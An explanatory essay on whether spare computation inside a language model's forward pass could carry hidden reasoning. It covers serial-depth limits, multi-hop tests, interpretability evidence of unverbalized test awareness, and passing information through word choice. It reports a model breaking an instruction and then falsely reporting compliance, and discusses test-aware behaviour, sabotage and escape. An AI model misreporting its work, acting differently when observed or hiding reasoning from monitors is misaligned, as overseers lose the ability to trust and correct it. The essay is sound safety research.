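# Whether spare computation in a forward pass could carry a second, hidden line of reasoning

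## The claim and what would have to be true

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, running its whole network once for each piece. It does roughly the same amount of arithmetic every time, even though some pieces are hard to predict and others, such as the closing bracket in a line of code, are nearly automatic. AI safety researchers have asked whether a model could use the spare computation on easy pieces to reason about something else, such as how to deceive the people who oversee it, while its visible output stays ordinary.

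Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports some evidence in this direction. Anthropic took readings from inside its model Claude Opus 4.6 while the model worked through SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The model's text almost never mentioned a test, but on 26% of the problems the readings pointed to awareness of being tested. The figure was 16% in a different coding test, which checks whether the model will do damage such as deleting important files, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

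The readings come from two extra copies of the model. One copy turns an activation (the list of numbers inside the network at one point) into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and counted the transcript as test-aware if the text for at least one token was. They call this rule arbitrary and do not claim that the measure is calibrated. The rule is also generous. If flags fell on tokens independently, a rate of about 0.6% per token would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. The figure therefore supports the claim that something in the network represented "this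 is a benchmark" at some moment during the work. Determining whether the model worked anything out requires some knowledge of how the network computes.

### How a transformer computes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (Claude Sonnet 4.5 splits the end of "crookedly" into "ook" and "edly"). A forward pass is one run of the network through all its layers to predict the next token. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again.

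At each token position the model keeps a long vector, the residual stream, which at first encodes little more than which token stands there. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After ten layers the vector is therefore the original plus ten contributions:

x₁₀ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f₁₀(x₉)

After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes there stays until a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can keep unrelated content in different directions. A second line of reasoning would have to keep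 its intermediate results in this stream. But Elhage and colleagues note that halfway up a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons feed into the stream as it has dimensions, so the contents have to overlap, which adds some noise.

Each layer has two parts, an MLP that processes each position separately and an attention part that moves information between positions. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the values, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

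No position reads a later one, so the keys and values of earlier positions never change, and the software stores them instead of recomputing them. Apart from the written tokens, only this store passes from one forward pass to the next. Later positions use it. *Reading Between the Dots* had two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer questions after a stretch of contentless tokens, such as dots. When the researchers transplanted the stored keys and values at those positions from one example into another, the answers swapped too.

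The arrangement puts an important limit on hidden reasoning. A result that layer 40 produces at one position is available to later positions only from layer 41 upward. Each hidden step that needs the previous step's result must therefore happen in a higher layer, however many tokens go by, and the chain ends at the top layer (GPT-3, for comparison, has 96 layers). A result can return to the bottom only through a token that the model writes. The longest such chain is called the serial depth. A taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, reserves the term "neuralese" for reasoning of arbitrary depth, which needs a network that feeds its activations back into itself, and puts "hidden parallelized reasoning" in a separate category. An ordinary transformer has no such loop, so extra tokens let it do more hidden computation in parallel but don't lengthen the chain.

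### Where the question comes from

Scheming means behaving well in training or under observation in order to pursue a different goal later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word for models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power. He put the probability of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

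One argument against expecting scheming is that it requires extra computation. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether to stop behaving well, so training should favour models that put all of their computation into the task. The reply is that a model with spare computation on most tokens gives up little by doing this. Carlsmith gives the original argument some weight, but says his estimate of the burden may not apply to models that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task. He credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for this caveat.

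(Two things share a name here. Per-token slack is computation spent on a token beyond what its correct prediction needed. The "slack" that Carlsmith writes about is how loosely training optimises the model.)

### Four conditions

For the reply to work, four separate things have to hold.

1. **Computation is spare while the visible task runs.** The visible task is the one whose output the model is writing. An easy next token does not settle the matter, because the model may be using that forward pass to prepare for later tokens. At the line break in the middle of a rhyming couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 already represents the word "rabbit", with which it will end the second line. The next token had no use for that word. The poem did.

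2. **The model can reach the spare computation, and it is deep enough for reasoning.** Idle arithmetic is not a general reserve that any part of the network can draw on. If a model has settled its prediction by layer 80 of 96, the last sixteen layers may well be idle, but whatever they compute has at most sixteen layers left in which anything can build on it, at that position or any later one. Spare layers near the top are worth much less than the same number further down.

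3. **Using it does not spoil the visible task.** Both lines of work share one residual stream and one set of weights. If they interfere, the model gets worse at one or both, and a drop in the visible task is something that training would push against and that an overseer could measure.

4. **Training has built something that uses it.** Weights do what training shaped them to do, and a network can have room for a computation that it never performs. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a measurement of how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, and the researchers make this reservation themselves. They estimate how much models could plausibly do invisibly, and they do not claim that current models hide anything.

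The first three conditions concern capacity and the fourth concerns use. Good evidence for one condition does little to establish the others. A model might have plenty of spare computation in layers where it cannot use it, or it might be able to run a second task without impairing the first but have no circuit that does so unless prompted. Whether the capacity conditions are met also depends on the kind of hidden activity being claimed, since there may be enough spare computation to look up one fact but far too little to make a plan.

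### Three grades of hidden activity

The least demanding kind is holding a concept in mind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the network with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The copy mentioned no fruit, but in the middle of "crookedly" the top word on the list was "orange" across a range of layers. It changed to "edly", the next piece of the sentence, only in the last few layers.

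The model did this when instructed to. Without instruction, the target concepts almost never showed up. But models also hold concepts that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in a staged scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the lens picked up the words "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything. The SWE-bench readings also belong to this grade, since a briefly held concept would look like one flagged token in a transcript.

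Computing a single result requires more. In the same copying experiment, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers of the same token, "seven". The model did a small calculation with an intermediate value, and none of it appeared in the output. Hagendorff (2025) uses the term "reasoning leap" for the ordinary version, in which the model goes straight from the last token of a mathematical expression to the token for its result. In both versions, the calculation can run from the lower layers to the upper ones within one forward pass, so nothing has to be carried over to the next token.

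A sustained line of reasoning over many tokens would require more. The model would have to reach a result at one token, keep it in the stored keys and values, retrieve it some tokens later, combine it with something new and carry on, all while the visible text moves ahead on another subject. Each step that depends on an earlier one uses up layers, which the model cannot get back without writing something down. Convincing evidence would be a series of internal states at successive positions, and a demonstration that altering an early one alters the later ones. The copying experiments do not show this, and one of their results suggests that sustained hidden reasoning is hard. Claude could hold two concepts at the same token position, but it had difficulty with a multi-step arithmetic problem while it was also representing another concept.

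Different parts of scheming seem to require different grades. Behaving better when a situation looks like a test may need only the first, since recognizing the situation and having a trained habit are enough. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds) more often in contexts that resemble a test. They then resampled one model's written reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained, and a 7.0% gap in type hints between test-like and ordinary contexts persisted. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%. Because the researchers trained the habit into the models, the result bears on whether a model can follow such a policy without mentioning testing in its reasoning, but it doesn't show how often models acquire one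 on their own.

Other items on Carlsmith's list look much more like the third grade. A schemer that sabotages its task has to invent excuses and keep its cover story consistent under scrutiny, and one that waits for a chance to escape has to tell real opportunities from traps. A held concept or a single sum seems insufficient for either.

People often mistake evidence for the first grade for evidence of the third, and the instruments make this mistake easy. A natural language autoencoder takes one activation and produces up to 500 tokens of prose about it. In one training transcript, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable declaring that it had used none. The autoencoder's text laid out an explicit train of thought about a grader and how to mislead it. But that text was written by the copy of the model that does the translating, so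 it cannot show by itself whether the original model went through those steps in order or only held a few concepts, such as a grader and a trick, that the copy turned into an argument.

The position of the concepts in the transcript can help tell these apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. References to deception appeared in the readings only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not as a plan to deceive.

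## Finding where a forward pass has computation to spare

Running a large model is expensive, so engineers have spent years looking for computation they can cut, using three main methods. Early exiting stops a forward pass once the prediction has settled. Speculative decoding uses a small model to propose the next tokens and the large model to check them. Layer dropping removes layers and measures how much performance falls. Each method can show that some computation was unnecessary for the output, as judged by a particular test, but engineers didn't design these methods to find out whether the model could use that computation for something else.

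### Stopping when the prediction has settled

Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so researchers can convert the vector after any layer into token scores and see what the model would predict if it stopped there. If the prediction is already right, the remaining layers were unnecessary for that token.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, tested early exit on T5, a model whose encoder layers read the input and whose eight decoder layers write the output. To find the largest possible saving, they used an oracle, a procedure that is given the full model's choice in advance and exits at the earliest layer that agrees with it. The oracle needed an average of 1.5 decoder layers per token for summarizing news, 1.3 for translation and 1.2 for answering questions, with no loss of quality. A practical system doesn't have the full model's choice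 in advance, so it has to rely on a sign of confidence, such as a wide gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. With that rule and a strict limit on lost quality, summarization took an average of 3.75 layers per token.

If a position exits early at layer 2, it has no keys and values in layers 3 to 8 for later positions to read. Schuster and colleagues copied the layer-2 vector up to those layers instead. The resulting summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with a reference summary, almost the same as the full model's 38.32. The skipped computation at earlier positions apparently made little difference to later tokens.

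These figures probably overstate how much computation an ordinary language model has to spare. The researchers trained T5 to predict from every layer, which encourages predictions to settle early, and the encoder had already processed the whole article before the decoder began. A few tokens also needed all eight layers, which the averages don't show.

More recent models look very different. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) applied an oracle to models that had not been adapted for early exits. The oracle stopped only when the scores for the whole vocabulary closely resembled the final ones. They looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

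| Model | Share of layers skipped, MMLU | Share of layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so 0.18% amounts to skipping about one layer every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer generations have less slack, though larger models within a generation tend to have more. They also find less slack in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. But that comparison involved one model of each type, and the model with the most slack in the table, OSS-20B, is a mixture of experts.

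The drop from about 80% of layers skipped to under 1% is partly due to the exit rule. A lot of computation looks idle if only the top token has to stay the same, but very little does if all the scores have to stay roughly the same. The stricter rule seems closer to what training optimizes, which is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 is useful work even if the token already ranked first.

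### Letting a small model guess

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first rejection and adds one token of its own. When the large model always writes its top choice, a guess passes if it matches that choice. When the large model samples, a guess passes with probability

min(1, p/d)

where p is the probability that the large model gives to the token and d is the small model's probability. After a rejection, the large model draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. As *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, the resulting text has exactly the distribution that the large model would have produced alone, however poor the guesses are. Good guesses only make it faster.

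The usual measure is the average number of tokens gained per check. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives it as

τ = 1 + a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ + …

Here a₁ is the chance that the first guess passes, a₂ is the chance that the second passes if the first did, and so on. The 1 is the large model's own token. If every guess has an 80% chance and the small model drafts seven tokens, τ is about 4.2. *Exstill* (2026), which describes a chip for running the small model, uses 4.4 as an example. At 4.4, the small model supplies 3.4 of every 4.4 tokens, or 77% of the text. Actual values depend on the pair of models and on the text.

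The large model runs all of its layers on every guess, including the ones it rejects. The method saves time because checking several tokens at once takes little longer than writing one. It therefore shows which tokens are predictable, but not which layers, if any, were idle, so it doesn't establish that the large model had computation to spare on 77% of its tokens.

The small model also benefits from reading what the large model has already written. In the couplet from the previous section, a small model might easily guess "rabbit" by the end of the line, but only because Claude had planned the rhyme several tokens earlier. So a token can be easy to predict because the large model did the work at another token that looked equally easy.

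Acceptance under sampling is even weaker evidence. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes that acceptance depends on how much the two models' probability distributions overlap. If the small model guesses a word it gave a 50% probability and the large model gives that word 40%, the guess passes four times out of five, even if the large model gives a different word a higher probability.

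### Removing layers

Layer dropping tests the network more directly. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for a block of consecutive layers whose output vector points in nearly the same direction as its input. They deleted the block, connected the layers on either side, and trained the model a little more to repair the damage. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half of its 80 layers before its MMLU score collapsed to the level of guessing. Qwen models could lose about 20% of theirs.

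Other measurements on the same pruned models gave weaker evidence of spare computation. Next-token prediction error rose steadily as more layers were removed, and scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, began to fall with any pruning. An MMLU score depends only on which of four answers the model ranks highest for each question, so a layer can do useful computation without affecting the score.

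In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and retrained it on answers generated by the original model. The pruned model kept nearly 90% of the original's performance on classification tasks, but only 63.4% on tasks that required writing out a solution. Even when they retrained every weight on GSM8K problems, the pruned Llama scored 51.5% on that benchmark, against 79.3% for the original.

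They also removed layers one at a time. Removing some made little difference, but others supported quite specific skills. Without certain middle layers, Llama got far more sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 wrong, although it only had to produce a single digit. Without layer 23, a Qwen model made many more errors in matching brackets. A closing bracket is the standard example of a token that needs hardly any computation, yet it depends on particular layers. The intact network produces it easily, but might not be able to do so with less computation.

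The residual stream changes little from one layer to the next, but Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that this is weak evidence for idle layers. After 40 layers, the vector is the sum of the original and 40 contributions, so the next contribution can change it only slightly, even if its content is entirely new. Their "effective depth" measures how many clearly different states the vector passes through. If all L layers made equally large and completely unrelated contributions, the effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers. Real models with 7 billion parameters or more score between 1.15 and 2.30. Most fall below the reference value because their layers make correlated contributions, and Gahtan and colleagues warn against interpreting these low scores as unused depth.

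For hidden reasoning, it matters whether a layer helps with the current token or produces something that later tokens use. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) separated these two effects in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time. Layers in the second half of the network mattered about as much for the current prediction as earlier ones. But skipping those later layers only at earlier positions changed almost nothing at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. They interpret this to mean that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token and doesn't compute results for reuse. They also found no sign that harder maths problems, or questions with more hops, made the model do its work in later layers.

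So the second half of the network is active, but in these tests it did very little that a sustained line of reasoning would need. A hidden chain of reasoning in those layers would have to leave results for later positions to use, so skipping the layers would disturb those positions. The main measurements used only ten GSM8K problems, so they can't rule out hidden reasoning in other situations, and they don't show that the layers are incapable of carrying it.

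Findings also differ on where the most redundant layers are. Gromov and colleagues found them just before the final layer, while *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) cites evidence that they are in the middle. Their location considerably affects how much reasoning could fit in them.

### How long a hidden chain can get

The limit on hidden chains from the previous section follows from the way each layer updates the residual stream. Write h(t, l) for the residual vector at position t after layer l:

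h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + F( h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(t, l−1) )

F stands for the attention and MLP parts of layer l together. Every term on the right-hand side comes from layer l−1, at position t or earlier, so each step of a hidden chain moves up at least one layer. In a model with L layers, a chain that starts from a result of layer n can therefore continue for at most L − n layers. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* makes the same point, that a network with L layers gives L layers of processing whatever path the data takes.

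The limit is a number of layers, and a layer does not correspond to exactly one step of reasoning. One layer can do two small operations in a row, because its MLP works on what its attention has just added. But a step that a person would recognize, such as recalling who someone is married to, may take several layers.

Now take a model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens, and suppose that every prediction has settled by layer 50. Suppose also that the 30 layers above are completely idle, which is generous in view of the pruning results. The model then has

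1,000 × 30 = 30,000

idle layer applications, out of 80,000 in total. That sounds like plenty of room for a second line of thought. But a chain that begins in the idle layers can pass through at most 30 of them in sequence, and this would still be true if the model wrote a million tokens. If each step of reasoning took five layers, the chain would have six steps. The rest of the idle computation could only run alongside it.

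A hidden chain of reasoning can be spread over the whole text, but it would still have only 30 layers. Layer 51 might compute the first step at token 10, layer 52 might use the result at token 300, and layer 80 might finish at token 1,000. Written reasoning isn't limited to those 30 layers, because each new token is fed back in at the first layer. Over 1,000 tokens, it could in principle pass through 80,000 layers in sequence.

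How long a chain could get depends on how the exit layers are distributed, which averages like those of Schuster and colleagues or Wei and colleagues don't show. Suppose half of the tokens settle at layer 20 and the other half need all 80 layers. The average is still 50 and there are still 30,000 idle layer applications, but now there are 60 at each of 500 positions. A chain that begins at layer 21 could pass through 60 layers, twice as many as before. The hard tokens in between wouldn't interrupt it, because attention can reach back past them.

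### Spare width, other positions and the choice of words

So far the example has counted only whole idle layers. A layer that the visible task needs may still have neurons and directions in the residual stream that the task isn't using. A hidden computation could use them to run alongside the visible one from the first layer onward, which would give it up to 80 layers instead of 30, at the risk of some interference. Early exiting and layer dropping can't detect this spare capacity because they keep or discard each layer as a whole. A layer would look indispensable even if the visible task needed only a tenth of it. The tiny figures that Wei and colleagues report are therefore compatible with a lot of unused width.

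A model can also work at many positions at once. One commenter on the forum post gives the example of a list of capital cities and a question about which country the second city is in. The model has probably looked up all the countries while reading the list, before it is clear which one it will need. Working in advance can also shorten a chain in which a second step depends on the result of a first, because the model can carry out the second step for every possible result and discard the ones it doesn't need. The work grows quickly, since four steps with ten possible results each make 10,000 combinations. Another commenter points out that a step which normally takes many layers might take only three if the model can divide it among several positions. Extra positions, including those of filler tokens, might therefore let a model fit more reasoning steps under the same limit.

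Finally, the limit applies only to chains that never pass through written text, and a model doing a visible task is constantly writing text. Its choice of words can carry a result back to the bottom layer even if the words don't look like reasoning. The forum post mentions this only as a theoretical possibility. A word choice can carry more information when it is less predictable. Choosing between two equally likely synonyms conveys one bit, so passing on a three-digit number would take about ten such choices. If the model gives one word 99% and the other 1%, the choice conveys only about 0.08 bits on average. The model can therefore pass on the least through its wording at the most predictable tokens, which is where one would expect the most spare computation.

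## Measuring how many reasoning steps fit in one forward pass

The number of layers limits the length of a hidden chain, so to judge what 30 spare layers could hold, we need to know how many layers a model uses for one step that a person would recognize. Researchers try to measure this with questions that require several facts in sequence. For example, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, includes a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to find the year, 1984, and then the host. Each lookup is called a hop, and the intermediate fact, which the question never states, is called the bridge entity. If the model answers "the United States" without writing anything first, it seems to have done both hops in its activations.

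### What a correct answer shows

This conclusion holds only if the model did not write down the year. Researchers usually tell the model to answer at once, or limit the length of its answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) capped answers at 32 tokens on two multiple-choice exams and at 256 on a programming test, and acknowledges that an answer of m tokens takes m forward passes. This is a serious gap in the control, because a model could write out all the intermediate results of a short sum in 32 tokens, and each one would go back in at the bottom layer. A strict test has to score the first token of the answer and use a model that either has no separate reasoning phase before the visible answer or lets researchers turn that phase off.

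The model must also know both facts, since otherwise a wrong answer isn't evidence about its reasoning. Researchers check this by asking for each fact separately. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that a model can answer every single-fact question correctly and still recall the same facts only weakly in the longer question. Some apparent failures to combine facts may therefore be failures to retrieve one of them.

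Shortcuts are the hardest thing to rule out. The model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together many times in training, or it may guess a country that is often the right answer. Yang and colleagues remove questions where the first name and the answer might have appeared together in the training text. This filtering can only be approximate when a company hasn't published its training data, and an association can also form indirectly, through documents that don't mention the two together. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the knowledge needed for the first hop. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general, that a high score on a reasoning test may come from easier retrieval.

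Invented facts get around this problem, because no shortcut can exist for them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that combined them. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was learned in ordinary training. Success on such questions is strong evidence of latent reasoning, but failure is much weaker evidence against it, since the models evidently could combine an invented fact with one from ordinary training. Facts learned in a short round of extra training may just be harder to combine with each other.

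### Where the second hop gets lost

Models often know both facts and still get the combined question wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the name for this, the compositionality gap, to a 2023 paper by Press and colleagues. Results from Liu and colleagues can be used to calculate the gap for two small models, GPT-J-6B (2021) and Llama3-8B. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops, and sorted the questions by whether the model knew every fact involved. When a model knew every fact, it answered the following share of questions correctly.

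| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama3-8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

The four-hop result for Llama3-8B is odd. If the model had a 59% chance of making each connection, independently of the others, it would answer about 35% of three-hop questions and 21% of four-hop questions. It did better than that, and it was no less accurate on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones. The four-hop questions may involve easier facts, or their answers may be easier to guess. Either way, these percentages don't translate directly into a number of reasoning steps.

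In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues offered an explanation for the failures. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, they found that models often retrieve the bridge entity correctly, but the higher layers don't use it. Liu and colleagues report that performance on multi-hop questions improved when the researchers inserted activations from later layers into earlier ones. So the model had the information it needed and could use it, but the information had arrived too high in the network. This fits with work, reviewed by Wang and colleagues, that locates many factual associations in the lower and middle layers. If the model works out "1984" only after it has passed the layers that store the Olympic hosts, it can't look up the second fact.

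This makes idle upper layers less useful for a hidden chain than their number suggests. They might do arithmetic or compare two things, but a step that requires recalling a fact could fail there even with many layers left.

More recent models do better, at least on easy questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to the maximum on the 50 two-hop prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the Jacobian lens. When they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant" and let the forward pass continue, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

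Nobody filtered these prompts for shortcuts, and "webs" and "eight legs" must often appear together in text. But the swap itself tests for shortcuts, because replacing the spider should make no difference if the model goes straight from webs to eight. Across the 50 prompts, swapping the bridge entity produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the remaining trials, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have captured only part of the concept.

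The researchers also compared swapping the bridge entity with swapping the answer itself. The bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. In an 80-layer model that would be 13 or 14 layers, a rough estimate of how many layers separate the bridge entity from the answer.

### Whether the hops happen in order

Liu and colleagues dispute the assumption that each hop has to wait for the one before it. They used Patchscopes, which takes the activation from one token and layer, inserts it into a different prompt, and treats what the model writes there as a description of the activation. For each entity in a chain, they recorded the earliest layer at which it appeared in these descriptions.

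On two-hop questions, Liu and colleagues found that the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. In Llama3-8B, the bridge entity first appeared at around layer 4.6 on average, at the token that names the subject of the question, and the answer first appeared at around layer 10.1, at the last token. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the answer readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion. In their account, the early layers retrieve many candidates at once based on the question's wording, and attention in later layers selects the relevant one. For example, a question that ends "in the country of" would make some countries more likely before the model has established which year or person the question is about.

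If this account is right, four hops don't necessarily take four times the depth of one. But the model can only save depth when the wording of the question already points towards the answer. A model working out something new, such as which of several unfamiliar people has access to a server, would have much less to guess from.

There are also reasons to doubt that the early answer contributes much to the final one. Liu and colleagues disturbed activations in different places and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than disturbing them at the subject. In Llama3-8B, where the inversion on four-hop questions is clearest, it had a much smaller effect. GPT-J doesn't show such a clear inversion on those questions. Its answer first appears at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge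 entity at layer 5.4. Patchscopes also runs the model again on the activation it is reading, so some of what it finds may come from recall during that second run. Liu and colleagues filtered out noisy descriptions from the early layers, but the filter might miss a plausible answer that the second run had added.

I think the most reasonable reading is that both things happen.

 Early guesses narrow down the candidates, and a stronger model then relies more on the actual chain of facts to choose between them.

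### A sum in three steps

Arithmetic shows the order more clearly, because each intermediate value is a definite number and the model is unlikely to have memorized the whole expression. The researchers behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression

(4 + 17) × 2 + 7

and it answered 49 without writing any working. A person would calculate 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers followed the three numbers through the layers at the last token of the prompt, on a scale where 0 is the bottom of the network and 100 is the top.

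None of the numbers appears in the first third of the network. All three then rise together in the lens's ranking until they separate at a depth of around 71. The number 21 reaches first place, 42 follows about eight points later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers. The researchers also transplanted activations between runs and found that the same depths mattered for the answer.

The eight-point gap is imprecise. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so neighbouring readings are about four points apart, and the real gap could be between about 4 and 12 points. The lens is also less reliable for numbers than for many other concepts. In a separate experiment, swapping one number word for another at normal strength failed to produce the matching answer in all 48 trials. The transplanted activations are therefore important, because without them the lens might only be showing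 when a number becomes easy to read.

We can use these gaps to estimate how much depth a second chain would need. The same researchers found that the layers from about 38 to 92 on their scale hold the kind of content the model reasons with, while those above 92 mostly prepare the next token. For the table, we assume that an arithmetic step takes 8% of the depth, a factual hop takes 17%, and a hidden chain has to finish by 92. The table covers the two examples of idle upper layers from the previous sections, and a chain that shares the whole middle band with the visible task.

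| Layers available to the second chain | Usable share of depth | Arithmetic steps | Factual hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 16 of 96 | 9% | 1 | 0 |
| Top 30 of 80 | 30% | 3 | 1 |
| The band from 38 to 92, shared with the visible task | 54% | 6 | 3 |

The second row's estimate of three arithmetic steps could be anywhere from two to seven, given the range of gaps that the sampling allows. The estimate also mixes two models, because the 17% comes from Sonnet 4.5, and it applies a median over easy questions to every hop.

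The last row is probably too generous. In the sum, 21 didn't reach first place until depth 71, and the band starts at 38, so getting the first result took about four times as much depth as getting from the first to the second. A hidden chain with a similarly slow start would have room for three steps in total. The one factual hop in the second row may also be too generous, given Biran and colleagues' finding about facts that arrive too late.

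On the other hand, some chains could be shorter than the table implies, because a model can learn to do in one step what a person does in two, and it can prepare several possible results in parallel. The example shows what one correct three-step calculation looked like in Opus 4.5, but it doesn't show that three steps is the most the model can manage.

Spreading the steps over several tokens wouldn't change the totals, since the limit on depth applies across tokens too. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this limit as "opaque serial depth". *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that in models with public weights, this depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put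 the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, any large improvement in hidden reasoning since GPT-4 must have come mostly from better use of the layers.

### Measuring hidden reasoning in human time

Depth sets an upper limit on how many reasoning steps fit in one forward pass, but a model may fall far short of it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend tracking depth alongside direct tests of what models can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research's study of task-completion time horizons, mentioned in the first section, is one such test. The general method is to collect problems, record how long skilled people take to solve each one, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as that time increases. The 50% time horizon is the human solving time at which the curve puts the model's success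 rate at half.

The result covers many kinds of step at once, so nobody has to decide what counts as a hop. But the number depends a good deal on choices unrelated to the model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to an online collection of mathematical programming problems, with models that were allowed to reason in writing. DeepSeek-v3.2 had a horizon of 22 minutes at 50% reliability and 12 minutes at 80%. According to the paper, each horizon is sensitive to how the human times are measured, and the estimated trend over time rests on only seven points.

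The minutes are also hard to interpret when a model answers without written reasoning. A person solving a competition problem spends time reading, copying figures and checking for slips. A model reads the whole problem in parallel and may recognize its type immediately. Two problems that each take a person three minutes could therefore require very different serial depths. One might need a single unusual idea, and the other twenty routine steps that each depend on the last. Competition problems also have short, definite answers and state everything the solver needs. Deceiving an overseer has neither property, so a horizon measured on mathematics is a poor guide to how long a deceptive plan a model could work out without writing out its reasoning.

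### How many steps a strategy needs

Three factual hops would be enough for a model to recognize a test, recall that careful behaviour helps in tests, and choose the careful option. A trained habit, like the one Montoya and colleagues gave their coding models, would need even fewer.

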